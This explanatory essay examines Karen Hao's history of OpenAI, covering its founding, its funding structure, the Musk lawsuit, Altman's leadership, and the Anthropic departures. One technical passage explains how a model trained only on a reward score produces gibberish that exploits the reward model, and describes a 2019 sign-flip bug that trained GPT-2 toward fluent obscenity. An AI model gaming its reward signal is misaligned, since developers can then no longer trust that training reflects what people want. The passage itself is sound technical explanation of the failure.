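# Karen Hao's history of OpenAI and Sam Altman in Empire of AI

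## The book, its sources and its argument

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is a history of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI by the American journalist Karen Hao. Penguin Press published it in May 2025. Hao follows the company from its founding as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 to January 2025, when its valuation had passed $157 billion. In that time, OpenAI took billions of dollars from Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT, and lost and regained its chief executive within five days. Hao breaks off several times to report from Kenya, Colombia, Chile and Uruguay on people who prepare data for AI companies and people who live where those companies want to build data centres.

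OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition, which Hao emphasizes. Sam Altman, a former start-up investor, is OpenAI's chief executive. Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI with Altman and others, paid for much of its early work and left in 2018. Greg Brockman, another founder, became its president. Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist until 2024. Dario Amodei led research there before leaving with several colleagues to start a rival, Anthropic.

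OpenAI's founders promised that a charity would develop AGI for everyone's benefit, and in 2023 the charity's directors still controlled the company and could dismiss Altman. Anyone who hopes that good intentions or a well-drafted charter will govern powerful AI has reason to ask how that arrangement fared once the money arrived. Hao answers that question as an open critic of the company, so it matters which of her statements report events, which interpret them, and what other evidence there is for either.

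### Three days in August 2019

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked briefly at a technology start-up before becoming a journalist, according to Cadwalladr (2026). She had known some of OpenAI's future executives as students. In an interview for Downstream's *AI Industry and Society Impact*, she recalled wandering around dormitories in pyjamas with people who now build AI systems, and said the memory kept her from seeing them as towering or magical.

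Hao was covering AI for *MIT Technology Review* when OpenAI allowed her to spend three days at its San Francisco office, starting on 7 August 2019. The magazine published her profile in February 2020. OpenAI was then presenting itself as an idealistic and transparent research nonprofit, but Hao described it as secretive, competitive and already drifting towards commerce. In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for *The Nation*, Deck (2025) credits the profile with anticipating what the company became and reports that OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for three years afterwards.

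Hao moved to *The Wall Street Journal*, where she covered American and Chinese technology companies, and later wrote for *The Atlantic*. She was already working on the book when the OpenAI board fired Altman in November 2023, as she told Hendrix days later in *The Saga at OpenAI*. She therefore did much of her interviewing close to the events of 2023 and long after those of 2015.

### Who talked and who did not

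Hao conducted 300 interviews with around 260 people, according to the book's own tally as Hendrix (2025) put it to her in *Decolonizing the Future*. Some press accounts mistakenly give 300 people. About 90 of the interviewees were current or former OpenAI executives and employees. About 40 others had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. According to Downstream, 150 of the interviews were with OpenAI people, so about a third of the sources account for half of the interviews. Hao also had company memos, emails, messages from Slack (the chat program OpenAI staff used at work) and documents from lawsuits.

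Hao had a lot of access to a company that did not want to give it. Many of the insiders spoke anonymously, though, and their memories are better evidence of events than of exact words or motives. If four people who attended a meeting separately recall that it took place, who was there and what came out of it, a reader can be fairly confident of those facts. Their memories of what someone said there years earlier are less reliable, and their accounts of why are weaker still, since even a truthful witness can only guess at another person's motive. A Slack message settles wording and date, but whoever passed it on chose that message over others. Readers also cannot check whether an unnamed source lost a promotion to the person under discussion, for example, or still holds shares in the company.

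Hao told Hendrix that some of the people she interviewed love Altman and some hate him, and that the split tended to follow whether they shared his aims. This range of views gave her some protection against a sample biased against him. Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborates, and often expands on, virtually everything in Keach Hagey's rival biography, *The Optimist*. This agreement supports her account of events, but less so where she and Hagey spoke to the same people, because the two books are then partly repeating the same testimony.

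Altman would not speak to Hao. Deck reports that OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees at headquarters and then withdrew the invitation. She therefore had to reconstruct Altman's reasons from his public statements, from documents, and from people he had persuaded, promoted or let down. Where the book describes him telling two colleagues different things, his own explanation may well be missing. His refusal to speak to Hao weakens any later complaint that she ignored his side, but it isn't evidence that her account is right.

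Altman commented on the book once, indirectly. Just before publication he posted online, as Hao paraphrased it in an interview with Big Think, that some books about him were coming out and that people should read the two he had taken part in. Since there were only three such books, she took the post as advice not to read hers, and said that it brought *Empire of AI* a good deal of attention. She said that Altman disputed no particular claim, and that OpenAI had not responded to the book at all and was trying to draw attention away from it with a steady run of good news.

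### The empire thesis

Hao's larger argument, the empire thesis, is that the leading AI companies resemble colonial empires in that they take resources and labour from others under cover of a civilizing mission. In the prologue, which the bookseller Porchlight has put online as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she says the companies take the work of artists and writers, the personal data that people leave on the internet, and land, energy and water for data centres. They also depend on badly paid workers around the world to clean and sort the data. She grants that they do not practise "the same overt violence and brutality" as the old empires. Britain, France and the Netherlands each pointed to the others as a reason to expand, and Hao sees the same reasoning when an AI company argues that it must get to AGI first because someone worse might. Rivalry was a later addition to her argument. She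 told Hendrix that her earlier magazine series on "AI colonialism" treated the industry as a single empire, while the book treats each company as an empire of its own.

The other half of Hao's case is in the chapters on data workers and data centres, where her evidence is different because it comes from named people describing their own lives. Mophat Okinyi worked in Kenya for Sama, an outsourcing firm that OpenAI hired to help build a filter for toxic text. His team handled sexual content, and his quota was 15,000 items a month. Some of the text came from the worst parts of the internet, and the rest came from OpenAI's own models, which the company had prompted to generate horrific text to give the filter a wider range of examples. The pay was about $2 an hour. Hao told Hendrix that the work broke down Okinyi's sense of who he was, and that his wife left him, taking his stepdaughter with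 her.

Another Kenyan worker, Winnie, did tasks for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a measure learned from people's judgements. Her material was seldom upsetting, but the schedule wore her down. Hao explained in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that Winnie went months without a task and, when tasks came, worked 22 hours at a stretch because she had children to feed and no idea when the next batch would arrive.

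Hao's broader argument bears on the boardroom history mainly through her reading of OpenAI's mission. She argues that the promise to build AGI for the benefit of humanity works as an empire's civilizing mission did. It draws in talented people, reassures investors and excuses conduct that would otherwise need defending. In the prologue she calls AGI "largely rhetorical" and an excuse for OpenAI to go on seeking wealth and power. She now thinks this was true from the start. She told Big Think that she once believed OpenAI began well and went wrong later, but now believes that Musk and Altman disliked Google's dominance of AI and wanted to dominate it themselves. On this reading, OpenAI dropped the nonprofit form as soon as it got in the way.

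Hao's argument about OpenAI's mission contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that talk of the mission helped OpenAI gather money, staff and political standing, whatever anyone believed. Fundraising records and recruits' own accounts can show that, and it could be true even if AGI arrives and does everything Altman has promised. The second is that the founders wanted dominance and used the mission to disguise it. Hao's own reporting is evidence against a simple version of the second claim. She met people at the heart of the industry whose voices shook as they described how AI could kill their families, and she compares them to characters in *Dune*, where the makers of a myth end up believing it. She told *Scientific American* that it is really hard to work out whether Altman believes in AGI or has only found the belief useful. If so, her firmer statement about what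 he and Musk wanted in 2015 is a conclusion that goes beyond what she found.

Hao formed her thesis before doing most of her reporting on OpenAI. She told Hendrix that she had meant to write about the AI industry as a new form of empire, and settled on OpenAI because the story needed a backbone. An author who starts with a thesis will tend to notice what fits it. But Deck, who finds the imperial argument compelling, observes that it often drops into the background when Hao returns to the intrigue in San Francisco. For long stretches, a reader can accept her sequence of events and reject the imperial argument, or the reverse.

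### Reception, and a figure wrong by a factor of a thousand

Reviewers mostly admired the book. Hao's page for *Empire of AI* lists several prizes, including the National Book Critics Circle Award, and quotes the law professor Tim Wu, who called it "excellent and deeply reported" in *The New York Times*. Wu also saw it as a corrective to technology journalism that seldom leaves Silicon Valley. In *The New Yorker*, Benjamin Wallace-Wells called her reporting inside OpenAI exceptional, and was persuaded that the public should worry less about AI's supposed sentience and more about labour and the environment. Hao does not try to be even-handed. In the prologue she gives the attractions of generative AI one sentence and its drawbacks several paragraphs. This affects the book's tone and selection of material, but does not undermine its facts.

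The most serious factual challenge came from outside the book reviews, from Andy Masley, who had spent months checking popular claims about AI and water. He runs a Washington organisation that belongs to effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. Hao had written that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as all of the roughly 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, used her endnote to reconstruct the calculation. She had divided Google's figure of 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year, by a residential total of about 5.1 million litres. That total would leave each resident with less than a fifth of a litre a day for all uses.

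The residential total was in cubic metres, each of which holds 1,000 litres. In November 2025 Hao acknowledged a substantial error, as Molly Taft reported in "You're Thinking About AI and Water All Wrong" (WIRED, 2025). In her full correction on 17 December, Hao (2025) explained that a Chilean government document had labelled the figures as litres, and she took responsibility for not checking whether they made sense. With the right units the ratio falls from 1,045 to 1.045, and Hao now writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She had repeated the wrong figure in interviews, including the one with Hendrix.

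She corrected a second passage at the same time. In the first edition, she wrote that AI would be "consuming" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That figure came from researchers who were projecting withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take in and return. They expected about a tenth as much to evaporate. Hao changed the verb to "use" and made clear that the total covers electricity generation as well as cooling.

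Hao and Masley still disagreed about whether to use the maximum of 169 litres a second that Google would have been permitted to draw. Masley pointed to a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit that used about a fifth of its allowance. At that rate, the Chilean centre would have needed roughly 0.22 times what the residents use. Hao kept the maximum, arguing that any discount would be a guess and that companies sometimes ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain. "Could use" is literally accurate, though readers will probably take it as a forecast. Masley praised Hao for making corrections on both of his main points. WIRED noted that requesting more water for one building than a whole town's residential supply is still a serious matter in a country nearing its fifteenth year of drought. Google halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the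 aquifer.

Nothing in the OpenAI chapters depends on the Cerrillos figure, but the way it got into print is more worrying than the figure itself. Hao wrote in her exchange with Masley that the number had looked strange to her from the start. Her Chilean collaborator asked the water agency whether it had confused its units, but it never answered. She and her collaborator then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the dispute, took their agreement as corroboration, and printed the number. Hao did not say where those people had got it, and if it had reached them from the same agency, their agreement did not corroborate it.

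The same thing can happen with gossip in a company whose senior staff all know one another. Two former employees who agree about what Altman told a colleague may both have heard it from that colleague. Remembered conversations can't be checked with arithmetic, which is how the Chilean error was found, so the emails, Slack messages and sworn testimony matter a great deal in judging the rest of Hao's history.

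## From the founding with Musk to the Microsoft deal, 2015 to 2019

Hao (2025), in *Book excerpt*, begins the history of OpenAI with Elon Musk arriving late to a private dinner in the summer of 2015. The host, Altman, was then president of Y Combinator, Silicon Valley's best-known investor in new start-ups, and had invited a group of men to talk about AI and the future of humanity. Musk thought well of Altman, mainly because he seemed to share Musk's views on how carefully people should develop AI. In his lawsuit years later, Musk said that Altman had mirrored those views to win his trust.

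Musk had been worrying about AI for some time. Demis Hassabis, who ran the London laboratory DeepMind, once told him that a superhuman AI would follow people to Mars, and Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor it. Google later bought the laboratory. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and a friend of Musk, thought the next stage of evolution would be AI surpassing people, and called Musk a "specist" for objecting. Hao places this quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money* puts the break between the two men in 2015, a few weeks before the dinner with Altman, which would mean that OpenAI began soon after a personal falling-out.

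### A rival to Google

Much of the founders' correspondence is now public because Musk sued. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* catalogues emails, photographs and corporate documents from the case, and OpenAI published more emails in 2024 to defend itself. Each side chose what to show, and some passages are still blacked out.

Altman made his pitch to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. He had concluded that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, with start-up-like pay for the people who built it. A month later he suggested that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the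 good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

These emails are good evidence for part of Hao's claim that Musk and Altman wanted from the start to dominate AI in Google's place. The rivalry with Google appears in the first message, but the wish to dominate is harder to find. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he thought its victory would leave one mind ruling the world. He could have written this whether he wanted that power or feared it. Hao once read the founding more generously. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, recorded just after the board fired and reinstated Altman in 2023, she said that he and Musk had set up a nonprofit "specifically to resist the tech industry". Musk's fear of Google is central to both of her accounts, but she sees a different motive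 behind it in each.

Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, was the first to volunteer and recruited a founding team of ten. The most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had co-written one of the papers that set off the commercial rush into AI. OpenAI offered him $1.9 million a year plus stock, according to *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”* (Rivlin, 2025), an extract from a rival history of the industry. On launch day in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counter-offers, and asked whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000.

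OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments and promised research free of any obligation to make money. Musk had insisted on that figure because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending, and he pledged to cover whatever others did not give. But according to an OpenAI post reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

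The promise of openness had limits too. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever told the other founders that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought publishing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, but that OpenAI should eventually share less because an unscrupulous group might use published methods to build something dangerous. Musk answered, "Yup." The secrecy Hao found on her visit in 2019 was therefore something the founders had agreed to in private almost from the beginning. Musk's agreement weakens his later complaints about it.

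### The price of computing power

Sutskever also brought the belief that made OpenAI so expensive. Many researchers thought advanced AI still needed new techniques. Hao told Big Think that Sutskever thought the existing ones would be enough with far more data and chips.

Sutskever set out the reasoning in a July 2017 email. Breakthroughs in AI, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment runs longer than that, researchers lose track of what they were doing, and if it finishes sooner, they build a bigger model. Training time therefore stays at about a week, and the speed of the computers determines how ambitious the model can be. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Over four years that is a factor of 10,000, and a laboratory that couldn't keep buying new hardware would soon be running experiments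 that interested no one.

OpenAI's donors could not pay for that. In August 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought the data centre they needed would alone cost $100 million, most of what OpenAI raised in donations as a nonprofit. Altman saw a definite way to raise only tens of millions more from donors. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. Google researchers then published the transformer, a neural network design particularly suited to language. OpenAI made quick progress with it, but Rivlin points out that the resulting models were vast and expensive to run.

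Hao treats OpenAI's shortage of money as the result of a choice, and the emails support her. OpenAI could have kept funding university-style research as a charity, but by 2017 all four leading founders thought it had to try to match Google's spending on computers, which a charity could not do.

### The contest of 2017

In July 2017 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any longer. On 11 August, the day OpenAI's software beat a professional at the video game *Dota 2*, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. The founders spent the following six weeks arguing about who would run the new company.

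Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares. Brockman understood that a stake of 50 to 60 per cent was close to non-negotiable. On 13 September Musk proposed that he have the right to appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats between them, giving him a majority on the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected the board to grow to about 16, which would cut his share of the votes to a quarter.

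Brockman and Sutskever had already told Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who also worked with Musk, that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. They wanted an ironclad guarantee that power would be shared out after two or three years. When Zilis passed this on, Musk said he had had enough and that the two men should go and start a company.

According to Hao, Brockman and Sutskever at first favoured Musk for chief executive. Altman then argued to Brockman, a friend, that Musk was too unpredictable to be trusted with so powerful a technology. Brockman changed his mind and persuaded Sutskever to do the same. The emails fit this general course of events but do not record the conversation, so that part rests on Hao's sources. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Brockman. He said they had been about to commit to Musk's plan and had been ready to ignore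 the question of long-term control "while Sam stood his ground". Now they feared that the structure would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They noted that Musk had demanded to be chief executive while saying that he hated the job.

Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since the reasons he gave kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They raised these doubts with him directly in the 2017 email, while they still hoped to work with him. People who later accused Altman of telling colleagues different things had the benefit of hindsight, and some had grievances. The email is therefore unusually strong evidence that the worry was real and early, though it does not establish what Altman's motive was.

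Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He said the founders could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He then told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed ten days away to decide how far he could trust them. If Altman prevailed, it was partly because Musk broke off the talks.

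In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and live off its revenue, and Musk told the others that this was the only path with any hope. They refused. Musk left the board in February 2018, citing a conflict of interest with his work at Tesla. In Rivlin's account, it was Altman who turned down the takeover, because he didn't want to work for Musk. Altman then called the investor Reid Hoffman in a panic about paying salaries. Hoffman put in another $10 million. Rivlin doesn't mention Brockman and Sutskever wavering, so Altman's victory looks simpler in his account than in the emails.

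Altman formally became chief executive in 2019, and Hao told Big Think that he had not taken a very active role before then. The emails contradict her. In the previous four years he had proposed the organisation, suggested who should govern it, negotiated with Microsoft and competed to run it.

### The capped-profit company

Altman's solution was to sell investors a share in OpenAI's profits, up to a limit. By March 2018 he was talking to four or five large companies about a limit of 50 times their investment. When OpenAI announced the structure a year later, the limit was 100 times for the first investors, with lower limits expected for later ones.

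If one of the first investors put in $10 million, that investor could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep it all. The nonprofit would therefore get a share only if the investment returned more than a hundredfold, which is rare even among successful start-ups. Rivlin remarks that only a venture capitalist could think of this as a cap. OpenAI's answer was that a company that built AGI would create far more value than it owed its investors.

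The nonprofit board also controlled the new company, whose first legal duty was to OpenAI's charter rather than its investors. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Hao interviewed Brockman and Sutskever a few months after the change. She told Big Think that they were very sincere in believing they had found a way to raise the money and keep the mission. Her later statement that OpenAI shed its nonprofit form once it got in the way of domination is hard to reconcile with that impression, at least for these two. She said the first practical effect was that OpenAI could offer stock and so stop losing researchers to Google and DeepMind.

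Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and would build supercomputers for it. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider, so a good part of the money would come back to it as payment for computing. It also became the preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI developed short of AGI, and some of OpenAI's safety staff would object to these commercial rights. The two had dealt with each other on a much smaller scale in 2016, when Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote its products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotional conditions.

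### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, and a jury in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then, with Microsoft's help, turned the charity into a business that enriched them. He had given $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Press reports put his claim at $134 billion or $150 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and strip OpenAI of its for-profit status.

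OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google (The Decoder, 2026). They also argued that Musk himself had supported commercial structures, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

Both sides can find support in the emails. As early as November 2015 Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, and in 2017 he tried to get a majority of a for-profit OpenAI, so he can hardly have thought that a for-profit company would necessarily betray the mission. But agreeing to a business under his own control did not commit him to one under Altman's. He also made his funding conditional in September 2017, when he told the others that they could continue as a nonprofit and that he would pay nothing more until they promised to stay. OpenAI has emphasized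 another email, from December 2018, in which Musk gave it no chance of keeping up with Google and said that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He had left the board ten months earlier. The email shows that he knew how much money OpenAI needed, but not that he approved of how Altman went on to raise it.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they decided none of this. American Bazaar explained that his three claims had cut-off dates of 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022, and that he could not sue over harm that came before them. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Some of the correspondence also supports the finding. Altman sent Musk a draft of the capped-profit announcement in March 2019,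 and Musk's only recorded request was that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

According to The Decoder, the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations. Their decision therefore doesn't settle what the founders' motives were, or whether Altman and Brockman stole a charity, as Musk claims, or saved one, as OpenAI replies. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling had been reported as of early December 2026.

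### What replaced the cap

OpenAI had removed the cap by the time of the trial. Altman told employees in May 2025 that ordinary stock would replace it, and on 28 October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. An investor whose $10 million grows to $3 billion can now keep all of it. In return, the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares, so it gains whenever their price rises, without waiting for investors to reach their limits. But it gave up its right to everything beyond those limits, which would have been most of the money if AGI had proved as valuable as the founders predicted.

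At the end of 2025 the Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI has since filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time.

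The Foundation still controls the company. It owns 26 per cent and Microsoft owns 27 per cent, but only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026).

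## Altman's leadership, the Anthropic departures and ChatGPT, 2019 to 2022

Altman had run two other organisations before he became chief executive of OpenAI in 2019, and Hao finds the same strengths and the same complaint at all three. While a student at Stanford, he co-founded Loopt, a phone service that showed people where their friends were. It struggled to attract users, and another company bought it in 2012. Two years later, aged 28, he became president of Y Combinator, which he expanded from dozens of start-ups to hundreds.

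Altman's great strength was persuading people to back him. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, wrote in 2008 that you could parachute him onto an island of cannibals and find him king five years later. Altman's startup, Loopt, had achieved little by then, so Graham was praising his will to win more than his results.

Hao argues that the investor Peter Thiel strongly influenced Altman's ideas about business. Thiel believes a start-up should look for a market it can monopolize, because competition reduces profits. In 2014 he gave a lecture on the subject, "Competition Is for Losers", to a Stanford course that Altman ran. The extent of Thiel's influence on OpenAI is harder to show, because Musk and Sutskever also wanted to get ahead of Google and gave their own reasons in their emails. Altman's years with start-ups also left him with a preference for speed and small teams, which later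 made it hard to agree on how many people OpenAI should hire.

### Telling people different things

The recurring complaint about Altman is that he told different people different things. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* that senior employees at Loopt twice asked its board to remove him. A Loopt director has denied that the attempts were serious. Mark Jacobstein, an older employee whom investors had asked to act as Altman's "babysitter", told Hagey that Altman blurred the line between what he thought he could accomplish and what he had already done.

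His exit from Y Combinator is better documented. In May 2019 the firm announced that Altman was moving from president to chairman. A few months later someone edited the announcement to state that he had no formal position there, then removed that line. A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he did not know until much later. It is unclear from these records who caused the confusion about his status, or why. Graham has said publicly that the firm only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, but several of the firm's founders and partners say Graham privately told colleagues that Altman had been lying to them. Altman says that nobody fired him and that he did not resist leaving.

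For OpenAI itself, Hao has documents such as the vision memo Altman wrote for staff in 2020. The memo is good evidence of what he wanted all his employees to hear, but the complaint is about what he told them individually, and for that Hao relies mostly on people's memories.

One case from 2019 is better supported than most. Some researchers disliked working under Brockman, and Altman reportedly assured them that Brockman would have less authority. But Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if they both asked him to, so Brockman shared the power to remove his own boss. All three men have since confirmed the pact. Altman denies that he offered it in exchange for the job, and Brockman calls it informal and "purely altruistic".

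Altman's defenders explain such behaviour more kindly. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, says he is "not this Machiavellian villain" but someone who gets caught up in his own sales pitches and believes them. Altman says he used to avoid conflict too much. Others regard Sutskever and Amodei as failed rivals for his job. Someone who tells each colleague what they want to hear will contradict himself just as often whether he wants to avoid a quarrel or get his way, so even excellent evidence of the contradictions cannot establish Altman's motive.

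### The three groups

Hao describes three groups inside OpenAI, according to a summary of the book on the website Intelligibberish (2026). The exploratory research group wanted to extend what AI could do, the safety group wanted to prevent catastrophes, and the start-up group wanted to turn the research into products as fast as possible.

Intelligibberish calls the three factions irreconcilable, which seems too strong for these years. Amodei led both the safety team and the project to build GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had attempted. Sutskever was the leading believer in bigger models, yet he burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence at two company retreats, a scene Deck highlights from the book. The groups also needed one another, because safety researchers wanted powerful models to study and the start-up group needed models that behaved well enough to sell.

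RLHF served all three. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it to teach models what people want, and the company later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The technique also led to the strangest accident in this part of the book. Readers can check Hao's account of it against a technical paper by the people responsible.

### A training run in reverse

According to Hao, a researcher's small coding error reversed a sign, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trained the language model GPT-2 overnight to favor responses that people rated poorly. By morning, the model was completing every prompt with lewd text.

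*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system was meant to work. Workers hired through Scale AI read an extract from a book and four possible continuations, then picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used about 5,000 of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score text as the workers would. They then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that got high scores, using two million attempts.

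A model that chases the score alone ends up producing gibberish that happens to please the reward model. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary language. GPT-2 was trying to maximise

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the score from the reward model, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. β sets the weight of the penalty.

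While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced nonsense, because reversing the whole formula turns the penalty for abandoning ordinary language into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty still applied. GPT-2 was now trained to produce text that was as bad as possible but still read like English.

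To use invented numbers, suppose a cheerful continuation scores 2, an obscene one scores −3, and each has a penalty of 0.5. The correct totals are 1.5 and −3.5, so the cheerful text ranks higher. If the score's sign is flipped but the penalty is still subtracted, the cheerful text totals −2.5 and the obscene text totals 2.5. Gibberish might also score −3 before the flip, but with a penalty of 20 its total would be −17, so the model learns to write fluent obscenity instead.

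The text was sexual because the workers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Explicit text therefore got some of the lowest scores available, and the reversed training taught the model to produce it even when the prompt was innocent.

Hao has the essentials right. The reversal happened, the output was explicit, and the training ran overnight. Ziegler and colleagues admit that they were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. The single reversed sign she describes explains why the text was foul but not why it was readable, which the researchers found remarkable. The stakes were also low, because this version of GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text and had 774 million parameters, about half as many as the largest version.

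Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. A similar mechanism would have let any of the people labelling text halt the run. The suggestion implies that contract workers were reading the output as it got worse but couldn't stop it, while the people who could were asleep. Hao makes much the same complaint about the whole industry in her chapters on data workers.

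### The break with Amodei

Two of the paper's eight authors, Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. Hao traces the break partly to Microsoft's 2019 investment. She reports that Amodei's group was surprised to learn how much Altman had promised Microsoft, and feared those promises would make it hard to withhold a model they thought unsafe. Their fear was reasonable, because Microsoft's commercial rights covered technology short of AGI, and a model can be dangerous long before it reaches AGI. OpenAI might have had to refuse its main investor and only cloud provider in order to withhold such a model.

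Amodei's records support the claim of surprise, though they concern a different promise. For years he kept private notes headed "My Experience with OpenAI", which reporters obtained and described in 2026. He had begun drafting OpenAI's charter in early 2018 and had pushed for its most unusual clause, which said that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was careful about safety, shared OpenAI's values and came close to AGI first. During the Microsoft talks, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to protect it.

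In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that would let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him, and a colleague had to confirm it. Altman does not remember this. Amodei complained that Altman had agreed to one set of terms and signed another. He was not opposed to taking Microsoft's money, and had helped pitch the investment to Bill Gates.

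He stayed for more than a year after that. In 2020 OpenAI finished GPT-3, and Hao describes disputes over the model and how OpenAI should release it. Selling access to GPT-3 gave the start-up group a product and the safety group a current example of the commercial pressure they had feared. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior roles that year over disagreements about how to run an AI company given the technology's pace and risks, according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. They founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2023).

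The researchers who left to start Anthropic may have tried to remove Altman first. According to a November 2023 *New York Times* article, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, three people familiar with the attempt said that the scientist who founded Anthropic went to the board with other researchers to push Altman out, and that they left when this failed. In one of the angriest scenes in Amodei's notes, Altman summoned the Amodeis and told them he had heard on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything of the kind, and Altman then denied having made the accusation. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". If the *Times* had it right, he may have had some reason to be suspicious, although it is unclear from the article whether the researchers went to the board before or after that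 meeting.

Hao concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic differed less in substance than in style. Amodei's statements partly support this. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he denied that his group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation. He had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He was concerned with how to do it cautiously and honestly, so that safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

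Amodei's later explanations are more personal. In remarks summarised by The Decoder, he said he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that disagreements about safety were "not sufficient to leave" but that dishonesty made it hard to stay. By then he was competing with Altman for customers, and it suited him to present his rival as untrustworthy. But he did not invent the charge for that purpose, since his notes also contain it.

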